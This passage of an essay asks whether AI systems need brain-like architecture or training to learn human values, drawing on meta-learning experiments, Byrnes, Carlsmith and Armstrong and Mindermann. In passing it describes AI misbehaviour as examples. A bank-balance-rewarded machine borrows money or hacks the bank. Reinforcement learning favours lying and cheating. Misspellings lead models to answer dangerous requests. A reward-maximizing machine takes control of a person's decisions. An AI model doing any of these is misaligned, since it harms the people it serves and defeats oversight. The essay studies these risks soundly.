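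In principle, trained-in biases remove the need for a human-like architecture. Suppose someone judges whether an action is acceptable in each of 100 dilemmas. Their way of generalizing is a function that takes some of these judgments and gives the probability of the others. A large enough network could represent any such function, and the function can be defined without describing neurons.

Replacing the brain's structure is much harder in practice. A hundred yes-or-no dilemmas allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sets of answers, so training can cover only a tiny part of the function. The network has to extrapolate from the people it trained on to everyone else, and how it does so depends on the biases it had before training. The same is true of how it learns a bias, since a learned bias is itself a generalization from finite data.

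### What different networks can take on

The network's original design still matters. The counting exercises that helped LSTMs did not help GRUs, and distillation worked better in LSTMs than in transformers. In subliminal learning, the same data had different effects depending on the size of the adapter.

Teney and colleagues found that even among transformers, one standard activation function did better on prose and code, while another did better on school mathematics. Tuning the function raised accuracy by 1.3 percent in a model trained on many types of mathematics question, and by 3.5 to 7.5 percent in models trained on a single type. Functions tuned on text in scrambled order worked very poorly, so the useful ones had captured more than word frequency.

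In earlier work, tuned functions improved generalization in arithmetic and text manipulation in ways that more data or parameters did not. If this also holds for values, more training examples will not always make up for an unsuitable design.

These results count against the idea that any network will work, but they don't favour the brain's design in particular. The tuned functions belonged to otherwise ordinary transformers, and an engineer whose network fails to take on a bias can try a different network.

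The successes also depended partly on architecture. Griffiths and colleagues point out that information at one position in a transformer's input can direct attention to another position, much as a program looks up an address in memory. This may help explain why transformers learn so well from examples in their input. But new architectures alone did not make networks systematic, which suggests that a suitable architecture and suitable training were both necessary.

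Current training also leaves gaps that matter for values. Griffiths and his co-authors note that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead language models to respond unsafely to dangerous requests, whereas few people would find such a request more acceptable because it was misspelled.

### A hypothetical MLC for values

The premise about human values is harder to test, because nobody appears to have applied an equivalent of MLC, Lake and Baroni's training method, to moral judgments. In a hypothetical experiment, each episode would represent one person. The study examples would be some of that person's judgments, and the queries would ask the network to predict others.

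Suppose Ana thinks it is wrong to keep extra change a cashier gives you by mistake, but fine to tell a friend you like an ugly present. Ravi agrees about the change but thinks the lie about the present is wrong. Asked whether it is acceptable to praise a colleague's poor speech, the network should probably answer yes for Ana and no for Ravi. It would have to give both answers with the same weights, just as Lake and Baroni's network gave the same invented word different meanings in different episodes.

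Collecting the data would be expensive but possible. To match the size of Lake and Baroni's training set, researchers would need 100,000 people to answer 24 questions each. That would produce 2.4 million judgments, about half the number of human choices in THINGS.

Researchers could also start with simulated people, much as Lake and colleagues trained networks on a Bayesian model before adding human responses. De Font-Reaulx's formula could be used to generate these people, because it derives the value of an outcome partly from its effects on other things a person cares about. Suppose one simulated person values an illness at −100 and a loss of privacy at −40. A health tracker would lower their risk of the illness from 30 to 20 percent but would certainly take away their privacy. The tracker is worth 10 − 40 = −30 to them, so they refuse it. Someone who values the loss of privacy at −5 would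 gain 10 − 5 = 5 and accept. The study examples might show each person's reactions to medical check-ups and shop loyalty cards, with the tracker as the query.

Suppose the network trains only on everyday dilemmas with up to three considerations. The table shows which new dilemmas its training would cover.

| New dilemma | New item or new kind of episode? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana judges another white lie | New item | Many people in training judged lies |
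| A stranger judges everyday dilemmas | New item | The network has practised learning about new people |
| Someone is strict about lies but lenient about theft, a combination absent from training | Probably a new item | Both attitudes occurred in training, though not together |
| Ana judges a new drug with familiar benefits and harms | New item, if the description states the effects | She has already judged similar effects |
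| Ana weighs six considerations at once | New kind of episode | Training never required combining so many |
| Ana judges whether someone may delete one of two identical copies of a mind | New kind of episode | No judgment in training shows how people count persons who can be copied |
| A machine must decide whether to overrule Ana for her own good | New kind of episode | Her judgments of other people don't show how much power she would give a machine |

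MLC's record suggests that the network would do well on new items and poorly on new kinds of episode. Whether a new technology is a new item or a new kind of episode depends on why people care about it. Ana cares about the drug because it affects her health, which she already values. Copied minds raise the question of what counts as a person, which her attitude to white lies does not answer.

De Font-Reaulx is optimistic about cases like the drug. For example, he argues that a machine could easily infer that people would want to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy things they care about more fundamentally. He also argues that purely statistical methods must fail when an outcome has no precedent. Training on artificial people might therefore help if the network learned to trace effects instead of memorizing opinions. It would not help where people disagree about which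 effects matter for their own sake.

Designers could also train the network on large leaps, using episodes with study examples from everyday life and queries about strange thought experiments, such as ones involving copied minds. If the network practised such leaps often enough, they would no longer be new to it. But the answers treated as correct would be people's guesses about a world they have never lived in.

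People may also change their minds. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that a world transformed by AI will require people to extend their concepts and practices. Sometimes they will revise a practice instead, as when someone who thought eating meat was acceptable decides that it is wrong. The answer the network should predict may then not exist until the person has thought the matter through. Carlsmith adds that an AI's motives must carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones the first time it matters. The AI would then have no chance to learn from feedback, which Qiu and colleagues' models received after every round.

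### Biases that come from human limits

An unusual kind of mind may not generalize as people do, partly because people's circumstances helped to shape their biases. Griffiths traces many features of human intelligence to limits of time, computation and communication. People must often learn in much less than a lifetime, since someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived.

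Limited computation encourages people to break problems into parts. A computer can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest solution in an enormous table. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves, but they proceed in stages, such as completing one side first, and their instructions fit in a short booklet. Similarly, Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because the moves slightly improved the chance of winning many turns later but served no intermediate goal a person could identify.

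Limited communication makes people depend on teaching, language and institutions that outlast any individual. Some researchers think language is made of recombinable parts because each generation has so little time to pass it on. Machines that can exchange data directly have less need for teaching, language or lasting institutions.

Griffiths's argument is about intelligence, but it may extend to values. A rule such as "keep your promises" is short enough to teach a child and quick to apply. It also helps people trust one another when they can't see each other's intentions. A machine that could calculate the consequences of each broken promise, or inspect other machines' plans directly, might not need the rule. It could then generalize differently from a person even if it had learned from the same examples.

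This supports sharing human constraints rather than the brain's wiring. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people more closely when they face similar constraints, and a machine that learns someone's values from a few reactions faces a human one, a shortage of data. Engineers can also impose constraints deliberately. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system reproduced how the order of examples affects people because it could keep only a few hypotheses at a time.

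Training might even reproduce the effects of a limit in a network that doesn't have that limit. A network trained on human solutions to the Rubik's cube could learn to work in stages, completing one side first, even though its computing power didn't require this. If engineers then rewarded it for using fewer moves, this would favor abandoning the stages. Human-like moral rules might disappear in the same way if later training rewarded results that the rules prevented.

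### Whether a machine needs innate drives

Steve Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem raises a different objection, about what people want. Byrnes (2026) estimates in *Two subsystems* that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends it rewards and other signals. In his deliberately simplified example, a human's brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, so two fairly similar learning systems would acquire very different aims.

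In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including moral ones, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function. To show why reasoning alone might not produce them, he imagines telling someone that they ought to put pebbles in their ears. The listener can keep asking why, and no answer will motivate them unless it connects with something they already care about. Byrnes thinks innate social drives provide that connection in ethics.

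He also points to capable people with sociopathy, who can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just but feel no motivation to act accordingly. His evidence is informal and draws partly on people he has known. Still, a network could similarly predict Ana's judgments without being disposed to act on them, so the substitution argument needs the further premise that training can also connect the judgments to action.

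Byrnes's account also complicates Griffiths's comparison between evolution and meta-learning. Byrnes thinks evolution mostly left the learning part of the brain to start from scratch and built its specific requirements into a separate part that steers the learning part. If he is right, good starting weights could reproduce human ways of learning but would leave out the source of human motives.

He expects developers to leave out social drives by default, because intelligence does not require them and nobody knows exactly how the brain implements them. Developers might instead reward a machine for something simple, such as increasing a bank balance. This would work until the machine became capable enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank.

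The main reply is that a machine can imitate the results of human drives, and Byrnes largely accepts this for language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) explains that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If people in the training text apologize after causing harm, the model learns to apologize in similar contexts. It also picks up human-like desires, habits and beliefs, because these underlie the behaviour it copies. People don't learn from one another so directly. Someone who sees another person queuing for ice cream learns where to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some or want to fit in.

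Byrnes doubts whether the imitation will last. He uses invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much models currently depend on imitation. The model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on feedback about its answers, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in that chance, or 95 percent. On these figures, most of the model's competence comes from imitating people, and its apparent kindness probably does too.

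Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour succeeds, which can include lying and cheating. Byrnes expects that the more of a model's competence comes from reinforcement learning, the less its behaviour will owe to human motives. He is most concerned about a future kind of AI that learns as the brain does and never imitates text. It would copy the brain's learning circuitry but not its social drives, and he considers it more dangerous than current language models. So on his account, copying the learning circuitry would offer no protection by itself.

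Byrnes instead wants the machine to share human drives, through a reward function that makes kindness and following norms seem good to the machine for their own sake. He says that writing such a function is an unsolved problem.

Others think he demands too much. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope says that how humans form values is not that complex and does not rely on principles very different from those of current deep learning. If that is true, ordinary training might reproduce both people's values and the way they acquire them. But the experiments in the table do not test this, because they train networks on the judgments and behaviour of people who already have values.

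Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He concedes that people would find it harder to predict how such motives apply to a new case, but he is somewhat reassured by how well existing systems generalize. His standard is safety, which is in some respects easier to meet than human-like generalization. For example, a machine that asked Ana before deleting a copied mind could be safe without knowing what she would say.

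### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

All these ways of imitating people assume that researchers can tell which human behaviour expresses values and which consists of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour cannot settle this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. If π stands for what the person would do in every situation, then

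$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows π still has to work out p and R, and any reward function fits if the planner is strange enough. The same behaviour is consistent with at least four explanations:

- The person wants R and pursues it with ordinary human biases.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
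- The person wants the opposite of R, and the planner reverses whatever it receives.

More observations can't help us choose between the four explanations, because all four predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any regularity we found later would already be included in π, which covers everything the person would do.

The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone who has p and R can easily work out π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π. Describing a person as wanting nothing, or as wanting exactly what they do, takes hardly any more information than describing π.

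Suppose, for illustration, that π takes 1,000 bits to describe. The absurd explanation that the person wants nothing might take 1,010 bits, and a realistic account of their desires and biases 1,200. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the absurd explanation has 2¹⁹⁰ times the prior probability of the realistic one. Reversing both the planner and the reward changes the length by only a few bits either way, so simplicity also gives little guidance about whether someone wants R or its opposite.

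The paper proves that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. It conjectures that a realistic explanation is much longer, because a full account would have to state the size of every bias in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

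Another example comes from poker. Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding, which could serve either of two aims that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them.

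Information about how Alice decided could distinguish the two explanations. If she calculated the odds from the cards, she probably wanted the money, and if she studied Bob's manner, she probably wanted him to win. An observer would still have to know what her brain states represent. But the example suggests that a machine without a human-like architecture could learn about people's values partly from neuroscientific evidence about how they reach decisions.

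*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, compares this problem with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability, but the choice between them has no practical consequences. Preferences are different because a machine acts on them. It would help Alice in opposite ways depending on whether it concluded that she wants money or wants to lose it.

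### Whether a trained-in prior supplies the missing assumption

People nevertheless guess one another's wants all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and people can't have derived them from observed behaviour alone.

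Whether meta-learning could give a machine these assumptions depends on the content of the queries. A network trained only to predict what people do next, as Centaur was, learns about π, which does not rule out any of the four explanations. In the hypothetical MLC for values, researchers could instead ask Ana which of her choices were mistakes. A network that learned to predict her answers might infer that she wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to cake, rather than that she wants to be ill and keeps failing.

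However, calling something a mistake is also behaviour, so Ana's answers are part of π. Someone who wanted the opposite of R and had a reversed planner would give the same answers. The designers therefore have to assume that her answers are evidence of what she values, and nothing in the answers can justify that assumption. In this sense, a trained-in prior moves the missing assumption from the learner to the people who choose the episodes and decide which answers count as correct.

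Moving the assumption is still useful because the designers don't have to write a complete theory of human bias. They only have to decide whose judgments to trust and under what conditions, for example after time to reflect, and the network can learn the details from examples. Other people can also inspect and dispute that decision more easily than a long list of biases.

The decision may greatly affect the result, because human judgments about rationality vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another experiment, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say they value. A network trained on answers from one population, questioned in one way, might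 learn assumptions that other people reject.

A brain-like architecture would not remove this difficulty. A machine with human circuitry and drives might make human assumptions about mistakes without special training, but its upbringing would influence them, as a person's does. Its makers would also have to decide that those assumptions were the right ones. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a brain-like architecture to training, since both require a judgment that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

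Even a correct account of someone's preferences does not determine how a machine should act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that maximizes an imperfectly rational person's rewards can have a reason to take control of that person's decisions. Their mathematical description of preferences does not yet include self-determination. If Ana cares about making her own choices, a machine would have to learn how much she cares, and it is unlikely to learn this from her judgments about white lies and extra change.
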